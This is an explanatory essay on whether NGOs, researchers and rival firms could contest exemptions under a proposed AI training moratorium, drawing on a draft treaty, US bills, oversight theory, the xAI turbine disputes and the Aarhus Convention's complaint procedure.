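# Civil society and competitor complaints against AI exemption decisions

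## Exemptions under an AI moratorium and who can contest them

An AI moratorium is a binding halt on AI training or research above a stated limit. People who want one mostly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, and think nobody yet knows how to build it safely. No such moratorium is in force, but proposals include a complete draft treaty that would allow some large training runs by exemption. An exemption is permission for a named project, or a class of projects, to do what the moratorium otherwise forbids.

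The exemption body is the authority that grants or refuses exemptions to applicants, which may be developers or states. Most of the people who would bear the risk of a wrong decision have no part in making it, and some of them may know things that the exemption body does not. Existing proposals offer very little to complainants, meaning the NGOs, researchers, rival firms and members of the public who contest an exemption granted to someone else.

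### What the draft treaty bans

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. The treaty would bind a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

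The treaty sets limits on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and is monitored, and above 10^24 the treaty bans training. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

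Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, at 3×10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. The ban would therefore cover a kind of project that had become fairly common.

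An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy. The Council appoints, and can recall, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. For a training run in the monitored band, the state concerned must give the technical body access to all the training code and data, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors from both countries must be at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it starts.

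### Why the treaty needs exemptions

Training limits are set in FLOP largely because FLOP are easy to count. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. A FLOP limit therefore stops harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and a lower limit stops more of the harmless ones.

Under Article IV(4), the technical body can authorise exemptions, called carve-outs, for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. A carve-out may allow a run above 10^24 FLOP while the technical body monitors it, or it may give runs in the monitored band a presumption of approval. Any member of the Executive Council can veto a carve-out.

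Article IV(4) contains no test of safety beyond the Director-General's opinion, no duty to publish the exemption or the reasons for it, and no way to complain. Scher and colleagues do require publication elsewhere. Under Article XII, a state that sabotages or bombs another country's AI facilities must issue a public statement that identifies its targets and its conditions for stopping. The lack of a similar duty for exemptions is therefore probably not just due to the brevity of a first draft, although they leave a good deal of detail to later annexes.

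If nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, nobody can be sure that a medical model will stay medical, yet an exemption above 10^24 FLOP depends on that prediction. After granting the exemption, the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, test it, and order a pause if worrying capabilities appear. But the body that approved the project also carries out all of these checks, and it may be slow to find fault with its own decision, or may have come to serve applicants instead of the public (known as capture).

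The prediction also becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued despite the treaty's research restrictions, a run of 3×10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. A standing exemption for a class of projects would therefore allow increasingly capable systems, even if no one decided to loosen it.

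Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the conditions under which states might raise a limit on frontier AI for everyone. Finke expects firms with an economic stake to work hard to satisfy those conditions, whatever the conditions were meant to ensure, and notes that other actors may spend resources on keeping the limit after it has stopped being useful. Exemptions seem likely to attract both kinds of effort, perhaps more strongly, because one firm gets the whole gain. Some applicants will learn to describe general models as medical ones, and some complainants will attack sound exemptions.

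### A drug-discovery model

To see what outsiders could do, suppose a firm wants to train a drug-discovery model with 3×10^24 FLOP. That is three times the banned level and about what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The application describes a specialised tool that proposes molecules and predicts how they will behave in the body. The Director-General judges the project safe, neither the United States nor China vetoes it, and the firm gets its exemption.

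A safety NGO, a university group and a rival laboratory object because they think the model is more general than the application said and might, for example, be good at writing software as well as proposing molecules. The rival laboratory would also like to see a competitor's project stop.

Suppose too that the firm and the technical body both believed the firm's description. An honest mistake like this is the hard case, because much of what the treaty offers outsiders depends on somebody having broken a rule.

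### What the three outsiders could do under the treaty

Only states can use Article XI, which covers disputes. A state with a concern notifies the state involved, which must acknowledge within 36 hours and give a clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the concern, the Executive Council can help to adjudicate. The NGO could ask a friendly government to raise the matter, but the government could decline for any reason. Even a willing government would find the procedure a poor fit, because Article XI is designed for complaints against another state and the technical body made this decision. The Council would also be judging an exemption that its own members had not overturned, and it can act only by consensus.

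The veto still provides some check on exemptions. The United States and China receive all of the technical body's information unfiltered, and each has a strong motive to scrutinise the other's projects. An exemption that gave one of them a clear edge would probably not survive. The veto is a weaker check when both governments want the same kind of exemption or trade one for another, and neither has to explain why it didn't object. Scher and colleagues set no deadline for using the veto, so a complaint that persuaded Washington or Beijing might still end the drug-discovery exemption, but the outsiders who complained would be asking a favour, with no right to a hearing.

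Article X gives whistleblowers generous protection. It covers employees, suppliers, researchers and "other persons with material information" who report violations in good faith. It voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them, forbids retaliation, and obliges states to offer asylum or humanitarian protection. An employee who knew that the firm had falsified its declarations could use it. But if the declarations were accurate, there is no violation to report, because the exemption made the run lawful.

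Article X also covers reports of "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", so a member of the university group might still argue that a general model of this size is such an activity. That person would then be protected from reprisals but not entitled to a reply. The argument would be hard to win in any case. Under Article II, an unauthorised run above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, but the carve-out removes that presumption. The doubters then have to show that something is wrong with a project whose application they have probably never seen.

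Article VIII, on research, comes closest to giving outsiders an answer. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, so long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A division of the technical body answers questions about where restricted research begins, and can move the boundary, at the request of states and "researchers or organizations". All three outsiders, including the rival laboratory, qualify. The NGO could ask whether a chemistry model that also trains on large amounts of code still counts as application-specific. The reply might be useful, but it would concern the category, and Article VIII(5) does not oblige the division to re-examine this firm's file. Scher and colleagues do not say what happens if the division's interpretation conflicts with a carve-out the technical body has already granted.

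Outsiders can contest an exemption only if they know about it. Under Article XIII, the technical body may share detailed information with the public if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That standard would be hard to meet for a medical project.

Later work on the same treaty has focused on detecting violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check that states and laboratories obey the research restrictions, and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at secret projects. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US securities regulator does, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The catalogue also includes reviewing controlled research plans at laboratories whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden kind.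 These methods help the verifying authorities detect rule-breaking, so they could all fail to catch a badly judged exemption, which breaks no rules.

### Two American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes from the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, and the sponsors' own description of current models suggests that some already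 have such traits.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit plans to the new department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". Such an approval is not quite an exemption, but an outsider who thought the department had misjudged a drug-discovery plan would be in much the same position as the NGO under the treaty. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary mentions neither exemptions nor third-party complaints, though the bill itself may address either.

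Sanders had already introduced a different moratorium in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, but not AI training, until Congress passes further laws. It has no exemption procedure, so there would be no exemption to contest, and it creates no right to complain. Unlike Scher and colleagues' proposal, however, it would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its water use and noise, and would require the later laws to let affected communities approve or reject new data centres.

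A community with that power is in a stronger position than any complainant because it takes part in the decision itself. This arrangement suits data centres because they have neighbours who can be asked. If the drug-discovery model is dangerous, it is dangerous to people everywhere, so there is no obvious community to ask.

### Four levels of outsider power

The strength of a right to contest an exemption depends on how much the authority must do after an outsider uses it. Such rights can be divided into four levels.

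| Level of power | What the authority must do | In the drug-discovery case |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a tip | Receive it, and perhaps protect the sender | The NGO writes in and may never hear back |
| Getting a reasoned answer | Reply and explain its view | The NGO learns why the technical body thinks the model is narrow; the file stays shut |
| Forcing a review | Examine the complaint, decide whether the exemption should stand, and give reasons | Someone compares the application with the training data and test results |
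| Going to a court | Defend the decision before judges who can overturn it | Judges ask whether the technical body followed the law |

The treaty allows tips, and through Article VIII it allows something like a reasoned answer on the limits of restricted research. It does not provide a right to trigger review, which would oblige an authority to examine a complaint and answer with reasons. The complainant could still lose, and training could continue during the review. Such a right needs rules on standing (who may complain) and admissibility (the conditions a complaint must meet before anyone examines its substance). It also needs a review panel, inside or outside the exemption body, to decide admissible complaints. Other fields have similar procedures. A committee under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, takes complaints from the public, and US communications law lets a rival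 firm file a petition to deny a licence.

A review would do more for the NGO than an answer, because only a review obliges someone with access to the evidence to examine it. The technical body could answer, truthfully and with reasons, that the application described a narrow model, but that would not help much when the description itself is in doubt. The evidence is in the training data and in tests of the half-trained model, which the firm and the technical body hold and the NGO does not.

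Scher and colleagues give courts no role in exemptions, and the judge in Scher's later catalogue is there to approve search warrants. Even if a court had jurisdiction, it would need a standard for reviewing the decision, and Article IV(4) supplies only the phrase "deemed safe by the Director-General". Judges could ask whether the Director-General had in fact deemed the project safe, and perhaps whether any reasonable official could have done so, but not much else. A review panel would have the same problem. Before outsiders can usefully contest an exemption, someone has to write down what a project must show to get one.

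## Deciding whether outsiders should be able to trigger a review

Even if a moratorium set out what a project must show to get an exemption, the exemption body would sometimes misapply the test. Someone would have to notice these errors, whether the body itself, a separate inspector, or outsiders with a right to object. Political scientists and economists have compared these arrangements since the 1980s, mostly with ordinary regulators in mind.

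### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's decisions for departures from what it wanted. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress examines only the decisions somebody has complained about, and it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups review decisions, accuse the agency and seek a remedy.

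McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a sensible legislator would mostly prefer fire alarms to police patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that upset nobody, and because it covers only a sample, it misses many that upset someone. With alarms, complainants do much of the work of finding harmful decisions. In their review of this literature, *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) note that an official who expects an alarm may also behave better to begin with. The distinction is still in use, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) has a section on it.

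The argument that outside complaints save monitoring effort is weaker for a moratorium than for Congress. There might be only a few dozen exemptions a year, and under the draft treaty the technical body can monitor every exempt run rather than a sample. However, the technical body would be checking its own decisions.

### Why regulators go soft

A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years usually do best by cooperating. The firm complies without a fight, and the regulator overlooks small lapses. But the same long relationship also allows capture, in which the two settle matters at the public's expense. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) points out that the usual remedies for capture, such as limiting the regulator's discretion, rotating its staff, and giving one agency several industries to supervise, also make cooperation harder.

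One proposal is to add a public interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same power to take the firm to court. A regulator who wanted to ignore a violation would then have to get the group to ignore it too.

Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, since a lenient regulator may spare everyone a pointless dispute. Reiss (2012) likewise argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. An AI exemption body would need the firms' help, because few people outside them know how to judge a large training run. It would also deal repeatedly with the same few applicants, all from one industry, and capture seems most likely under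 those conditions.

A right to trigger review gives outsiders much less than Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The NGO in the drug-discovery case could only make someone else review the exemption. It would not take part in the negotiations and might never see the file.

### Why it helps to have an opponent

An honest exemption body might still not search very hard for reasons to refuse. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. In the paper's model, there may be evidence for changing a policy in one direction, in the other, or in both. Evidence on both sides cancels out and the policy stays the same, as it does when nobody finds anything. An employer who can reward only the outcome therefore can't tell a diligent investigator from an idle one.

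In a simplified version, each search succeeds with probability *x*, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus if the policy changes. Searching one side earns the bonus with probability *x*. Searching both earns it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), because the policy changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search therefore adds only *x*(1 − 2*x*), which is 0.08 when *x* is 0.4. An advocate for one side, who earns the bonus only if that side wins, raises the chance of a bonus by *x*(1 − *x*), or 0.24, by searching, even when an opponent is searching the other side. The same bonus thus gives the advocate three times the incentive to make that search. If *x* is above one half, the second search lowers the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus.

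An exemption procedure already has one advocate, the applicant. A right to complain would add an opponent who gains if the exemption is overturned. Advocates hide whatever hurts their case, but that matters less when an opponent has both a reason to look for it and access to the evidence. In the drug-discovery case, only the firm and the technical body can see the training data, so the firm would have an advantage over a complainant unless the review panel examined the data itself.

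### Complainants with their own interests

Outsiders will complain about the exemptions that matter to them, which may not be the ones that matter most to the public. An NGO might complain about a famous laboratory rather than an obscure one because donors will notice, and a rival firm will complain about its competitors. Cameron and Gordon discuss Canice Prendergast's model of agencies that hand out benefits, in which clients complain when the agency turns them down but keep quiet when it pays them by mistake.

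A reason to let outsiders trigger a review is that firms refused an exemption will appeal, lobby and go to the newspapers. If nobody else can complain, nearly all the complaints the exemption body hears will be about refusals, and the easiest way for it to avoid trouble will be to grant exemptions. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, analyse how lopsided information from outside leads to lopsided political control. Outsiders who only ever challenge exemptions are biased too, but their complaints could help offset the pressure from applicants.

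Complainants who object to everything pose a more awkward problem. Cameron and Gordon describe a study of American judges by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, in which a dissent alerts the Supreme Court to a bad ruling. A judge with extreme views dissents so often that the Supreme Court may start to ignore the dissents. An NGO that opposes all large training runs would presumably object to every exemption, and its complaints would then not show which ones were unsound.

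Rival firms may be more informative than activists. In Cameron and Gordon's model, which concerns elections, challengers give more useful warnings than activists, provided voters can check the claims with almost no effort. A rival laboratory resembles a challenger. It has the skill to recognise a misleading application and a strong motive to speak up, so the exemption body could also learn something from its silence. The same motive could lead it to attack sound projects, so the review panel would need evidence it could check itself.

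Public interest groups can also be captured. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's wider work, argues that they underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that giving public interest groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. An NGO that relied on one laboratory for money or access to models might overlook that laboratory's exemptions and challenge those of other laboratories. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the role open to competition, so that another group can step in if one becomes too lenient. A firm would then have to win over every group. This may be easier in AI than it sounds, because few groups can assess a training run.

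### Evidence from complaints about pollution and street repairs

The best test of whether complaints change anything comes from China, where large industrial polluters must publish readings from their chimneys and drains. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran a nationwide experiment on these firms (*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, 2024). When a firm broke its pollution limits, citizen volunteers complained publicly on social media, complained privately, or did nothing, as randomly assigned.

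Public complaints to the regulator cut later violations by about 60 percent and lowered emissions. Private complaints had a much smaller effect. Buntaine and colleagues also randomly added "likes" and "shares" to some of the public posts, and regulators put more effort into those cases. The researchers also varied the proportion of firms assigned to complaints across areas, and found no sign that improvements at these firms led to more pollution elsewhere.

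The regulators seem to have responded more to the complaints' visibility than to their content, which supports putting complaints about exemptions on a public register. But the volunteers were complaining about emissions breaches that instruments had already recorded, so the experiment provides little evidence about how regulators would handle mistaken complaints. The regulators also didn't have to predict future capabilities, as they might when reviewing an AI exemption.

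Complaints also come unevenly. *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) studied over 100,000 reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and over 900,000 reports in Chicago. A city that receives no report can't easily tell whether there is no problem or nobody has reported it. The study therefore measured how quickly second and third reports of the same problem arrived, and found substantial differences between neighbourhoods, some of them along socioeconomic lines.

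Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are on the whole less transparent than federal ones and often lack the scrutiny from civil society that federal agencies get. Similarly, an exemption for a laboratory in a country with no independent AI researchers might attract no complaints, however bad it was.

### The xAI turbines

Outsiders have already contested one exemption for an AI project, although it concerned air pollution. In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. By August the county health department said the turbines needed no permit because they were temporary, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024).

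The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a group of public interest lawyers, asked the department for any permits and learned that there were none. Later that month, a Memphis coalition (2024) it represented wrote to the department to dispute the exemption. The coalition had to infer which exemption xAI meant, and suggested one for "nonroad engines", a category of mobile machinery. Ten months later the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, still complained that officials referred to a 364-day exemption without identifying a rule that contained it.

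SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the complainants' own lawyers, covers most of what followed in Memphis. In April 2025 the lawyers photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, though xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation. In June SELC gave notice that the NAACP would sue, and xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit. By then the first of them had been there for about a year, roughly as long as the claimed exemption would have allowed.

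In July the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and a local group appealed to the county's air pollution board, whose members are appointed by the city and county mayors. The board heard the appeal in December and dismissed it by six votes to one, the Tri-State Defender reported. According to SELC, the board dismissed it as moot because the temporary turbines were gone. The hearing lasted seven hours, but the board did not rule on whether the exemption had ever existed.

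A month later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its turbine rules and said it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The NAACP quoted this passage as vindication. But the law firm Clark Hill points out that the EPA also kept the option of reclassifying turbines as mobile engines, which would exempt them from a major permitting requirement.

The same argument is now before a federal court in Mississippi, where xAI built a second turbine plant just across the state line. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that these turbines would be exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP (2026) sued in April over 27 turbines without permits, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that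 she held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the regulator's opinion does not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable.

The outsiders showed that officials had the facts wrong, and so far the court has agreed with them about the law. But a ruling on an exemption of this kind came more than two years after the first letter, and it concerns a different site. A training run may last only a few months, and a trained model is harder to remove than a turbine, which can be towed away. A right to complain about AI exemptions would have to work much faster, and the panel would have to decide the question even if the run had finished.

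### Whether governments would accept it

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the Mississippi case and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not proceed over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. On 19 October the court allowed the department to join but refused to dismiss the suit. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the NAACP, quotes the court as finding that the Clean Air Act gives the government no right to end a citizen's suit unilaterally. Five days later, Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government does have this power.

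A government that goes to such lengths over turbines might well refuse a treaty that let NGOs question its exemptions for AI training. Washington could also object that the right would be one-sided in practice, since Chinese groups have much less freedom than American ones to challenge their own country's projects.

The best reply is to propose a more limited right to complain. A complaint could require the technical body to re-examine its own decision without accusing any state of a violation, and the Executive Council could keep its veto over exemptions. If people of any nationality could complain about any project, American researchers could contest Chinese exemptions as well as American ones. Each government might find that useful, because it would get extra scrutiny of the other's projects without making a diplomatic accusation. States have accepted complaints from the public under environmental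 treaties, but rarely where they thought their security was at stake. The two governments would probably not agree to a stronger right to complain at the outset.

### What outsiders can see

Probably the most serious objection to relying on outsiders to raise the alarm is that AI work is hard to observe from outside. The Memphis turbines were large, hot and visible from an aeroplane, and in Mississippi the public first learned that turbines were running when neighbours heard them. A training run, however, looks like any other work in a data centre, and a photograph will not reveal whether a model that proposes molecules can also write software.

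Outsiders would have some evidence to draw on. Researchers could compare an application with what the firm has published about its methods, if the exemption body released enough of the application. Rival firms know how much computation a narrow model ought to need, and former employees know what their old colleagues were trying to build. If an exemption is wholly secret, however, a right to complain adds almost nothing, and inspectors have to do the checking.

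### A hundred exemptions

Invented numbers help show when outsiders' right to trigger a review is worth having. If the exemption body grants 100 exemptions, 10 of them wrongly, and internal checks find 4 of those 10, then 96 exemptions remain in force, of which 6 are wrong and 90 are sound.

Let *t* be the share of the 6 wrong exemptions that outsiders challenge, and *f* the share of the 90 sound ones. The review panel then receives 6*t* + 90*f* complaints. If it always decides correctly, it finds 6*t* more errors. The last column of the table shows how many errors the panel would find, on average, if it instead examined the same number of exemptions at random.

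| True alarms (*t*) | False alarms (*f*) | Complaints to review | Extra errors found | Errors found by random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 9.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 5% | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 21.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5% | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 18.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In the second row, complaints raise the number of errors found from 4 to 7 out of 10 and trigger fewer than eight reviews. In the third row, complaints lead to just as many errors being found, but six out of every seven complaints are unfounded. In the last row, the panel would find more errors by ignoring the complaints and reviewing the same number of exemptions at random. In general, complaints find more errors than a random audit of the same size whenever *t* is greater than *f*, meaning that outsiders are more likely to challenge a wrong exemption than a sound one.

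Real panels make mistakes. Suppose this one upholds 80 percent of well-founded complaints and 10 percent of unfounded ones. In the second row, it would stop 2.4 wrongly exempted projects and about half a sound one. In the last row, it would stop 0.5 wrongly exempted projects and 1.8 sound ones, or nearly four sound projects for each wrongly exempted one. Someone who thinks a wrong exemption could end in human extinction might accept even that ratio. But a random audit would find more errors for the same effort, so the severity of the danger is a reason for more checking but does not by itself favour complaints.

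The table leaves out deterrence, which could make the right worth having even if outsiders rarely used it. In the table, *t* is also independent of the internal checks, but outsiders may notice the same obvious errors that the exemption body has already caught. The 6 errors that remain are likely to be harder to spot, such as the exemption for the drug-discovery model whose developer honestly misjudged it. If the NGO can't see the file, it can only guess which exemptions contain such errors. Its *t* and *f* would then be about equal, and its complaints would work no better than a random audit.

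## Taking complaints from the public, as the Aarhus Convention does

The Aarhus Convention is an environmental treaty that mostly European and Central Asian governments have joined since 1998. Its 48 parties, which include the EU, must let the public see environmental information, take part in environmental decisions, and go to court or a similar body when an authority breaks the rules. It is also one of the few treaties that let people who think a party is breaking it complain to an international committee, which must examine every admissible complaint. People have been able to do this for more than twenty years.

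Article 15 of the Convention required the parties to agree on a consultative rather than judicial way of reviewing compliance, and allowed them to include complaints from the public, which the Convention calls communications. The parties agreed on a review that included these complaints at their first meeting, in Italy in October 2002. The rules are in *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which provides the Convention's secretariat. A government that was not ready for complaints from the public could opt out of them for up to four years. A similar concession, perhaps a shorter one, might make a right to complain about AI exemptions easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

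### Who sits on the committee

Decision I/7 provided for eight members, and there are now nine. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments, and no two can come from the same country. Governments and environmental NGOs can both nominate candidates, but only governments vote. NGOs therefore have no guaranteed seat, but they can put forward someone no government would have nominated.

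The meaning of "personal capacity" caused a dispute in November 2025, when the European Commission nominated a member of its own Legal Service to the committee. According to the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), Norway, Switzerland and the committee's chair objected that the committee had always avoided serving officials, and the Commission agreed to a compromise candidate. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg add that the chair had promised to resign if the official was elected, and that EU staff rules oblige officials to act solely in the Union's interest. The Commission answered that it is an independent guardian of EU law and should not be compared to a national government.

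Decision I/7 does not explicitly ban officials from the Compliance Committee, so they are excluded only by custom, which is easier to challenge than a written rule. An AI review panel would also need a rule about people with ties to industry, because many of those who can judge a large training run have worked for one of the few laboratories likely to apply for an exemption, whereas plenty of environmental lawyers have never worked for a polluter.

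### Who may complain

Any member of the public can complain for free about any party that has not opted out. Complainants do not have to show that the breach harmed them. Human rights courts usually require such proof, which would rule out most complaints about AI exemptions because hardly anyone could show that an exemption had harmed them in particular.

Both individuals and NGOs use the procedure. Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*, a blog post by London barristers, describes two complaints against the UK from 2026. In one, an individual objects that the council for the Outer Hebrides approved an electrical substation after hearing from only two of the 860 objectors. In the other, the Lifescape Project, a charity, argues that the public has no affordable way to challenge government subsidies, such as one for burning wood at the Drax power station.

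The Convention's definition of the public includes companies, so a rival firm could complain too. It would gain little, since the compliance committee cannot stop a competitor's project. Rival firms would have much more reason to complain to a panel that could suspend an AI exemption.

Complaints must be in writing and come with supporting information. The committee must consider a complaint unless it finds the complaint anonymous, an abuse of the right to complain, manifestly unreasonable, or incompatible with the Convention or decision I/7. These grounds are broad and decision I/7 does not define them, but the default favours the complainant.

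The committee does not accept anonymous complaints, but a complainant who fears punishment or harassment can ask it to keep their name secret, even from the government concerned. The committee still knows who the complainant is and can ask them questions. AI researchers who depend on a laboratory for access to its models, or who hope to work there, might need the same protection.

The committee should also take into account any domestic remedy the complainant could have used, unless it is unreasonably slow or obviously inadequate. This is looser than the usual rule in international courts, which requires complainants to exhaust domestic remedies first, but governments tend to prefer a stricter reading. The UK is contesting both of the 2026 complaints partly because neither complainant went to court first. The Lifescape Project says it considered a claim but decided against it because the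 tribunal that would have heard it has no cap on legal costs. When Landmark Chambers reported on the complaints, the committee had not yet decided whether either was admissible.

### From complaint to findings

After accepting a complaint for consideration, the committee sends it to the government concerned, which has up to five months to reply in writing. The committee can then hold a hearing, ask for more information and consult experts. It can also gather information inside the country, but only with the government's consent. Both sides may take part in the committee's discussion of the case, but not in drafting or adopting its findings. Before finalizing the findings, the committee sends both sides a draft and must take their comments into account.

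Almost all of this happens in public. The committee keeps information confidential only under listed exceptions, and Landmark Chambers' *Ongoing communications against the UK* notes that every complaint and supporting document goes online. In the Chinese pollution experiment by Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, public complaints worked far better than private ones, so publicity may explain some of the influence of a committee with few other powers.

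The procedure gives both sides a fair chance to be heard, and the exchange of drafts probably catches some mistakes. But it would be too slow for an AI exemption, because the training run could be over before the government's deadline to reply.

### What the governments do with the findings

After consulting the government, the committee can immediately offer it advice. If the government agrees, the committee can also make recommendations or ask for a plan with a timetable. All other measures have to wait for the Meeting of the Parties, which the governments hold every four years. There they can endorse the committee's findings, declare a party in breach, issue a caution, or suspend the party's special rights and privileges under the Convention. They cannot impose a fine, and nothing in decision I/7 lets them or the committee suspend a permit.

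A party in breach then has to report on its progress. The draft decisions reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States* (2025) typically require the government to send the committee a plan of action by July 2026 and detailed progress reports in October 2027 and October 2028, and to attend the meetings where the committee discusses them. The parties then review the situation at their next session.

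Lawyers disagree about whether endorsement makes the findings binding. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) states that endorsed findings become the official interpretation of the Convention and bind the parties. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (2020), an article on the committee's influence, argues that the Convention gives the Meeting of the Parties no power to make law.

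The parties have nearly always endorsed findings by consensus. If consensus fails, a decision needs three quarters of the votes cast, or 36 votes if all 48 parties are present. The EU's 27 votes are too few to pass a decision alone but more than enough to block one, including a decision about the EU itself.

### The complaint against the EU

ClientEarth, an NGO of environmental lawyers, complained in 2008 that the EU was breaking Article 9 of the Convention, on access to justice, by limiting who could challenge its measures (case ACCC/C/2008/32). A private applicant who asks the EU's judges to annul a measure generally has to show "individual concern", which means belonging to a closed group of people who were identifiable when the EU adopted it. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, a journal article on the dispute, explains that environmental harm usually spreads too widely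 for this, so NGOs almost never qualify. NGOs could also ask an EU institution to re-examine its own decision, through a procedure called internal review, but this covered few decisions.

The committee published the first part of its findings in 2011. It warned that the EU would be in breach if its judges kept to the same approach, unless internal review made up for it. The committee put off deciding whether internal review did so because a case on the subject was pending before the EU's Court of Justice. That postponement accounts for part of the long delay before the committee adopted draft findings in June 2016 and final ones in March 2017.

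ClientEarth's *Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention rules EU in breach* (2017) describes the outcome, mostly a victory for the NGO. The committee found that the judges were still shutting out individuals and NGOs, and that internal review was too narrow to make up for this. For example, only NGOs could request it, and they could challenge only measures of "individual scope" that the EU had adopted under environmental law.

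The committee did not accept ClientEarth's argument that internal review was inadequate because the judges would not afterwards examine the substance of the original decision. It replied that the judges might still interpret the law to allow such an examination. It also declined to condemn the exclusion of whole fields, such as competition law, because it had no concrete examples of a breach.

The findings went to the Meeting of the Parties in September 2017. The EU would not endorse them, and the parties postponed the decision to 2021. The European Commission argued that it could not tell the judges how to interpret the EU treaties, so any change had to come through legislation. In 2021 the EU amended its rules to widen internal review, which Barritt and Leino-Sandberg attribute to the committee's criticism. The judges have consistently refused to treat the Convention as a reason to relax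 their own test.

The new law came thirteen years after the complaint. The committee had no power to give orders, but it helped to change EU law, and every NGO that has used the wider procedure since has benefited. However, the EU made only the changes that the Commission thought it could make.

### How often governments comply

*Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* examines the committee's rulings on access to justice from 2004 to 2012. The government had made some progress towards compliance in just under 41 percent of the cases and none in 59 percent. The article concludes that compliance depended mainly on how a ruling fitted the country's domestic circumstances, and much less on whether it was binding.

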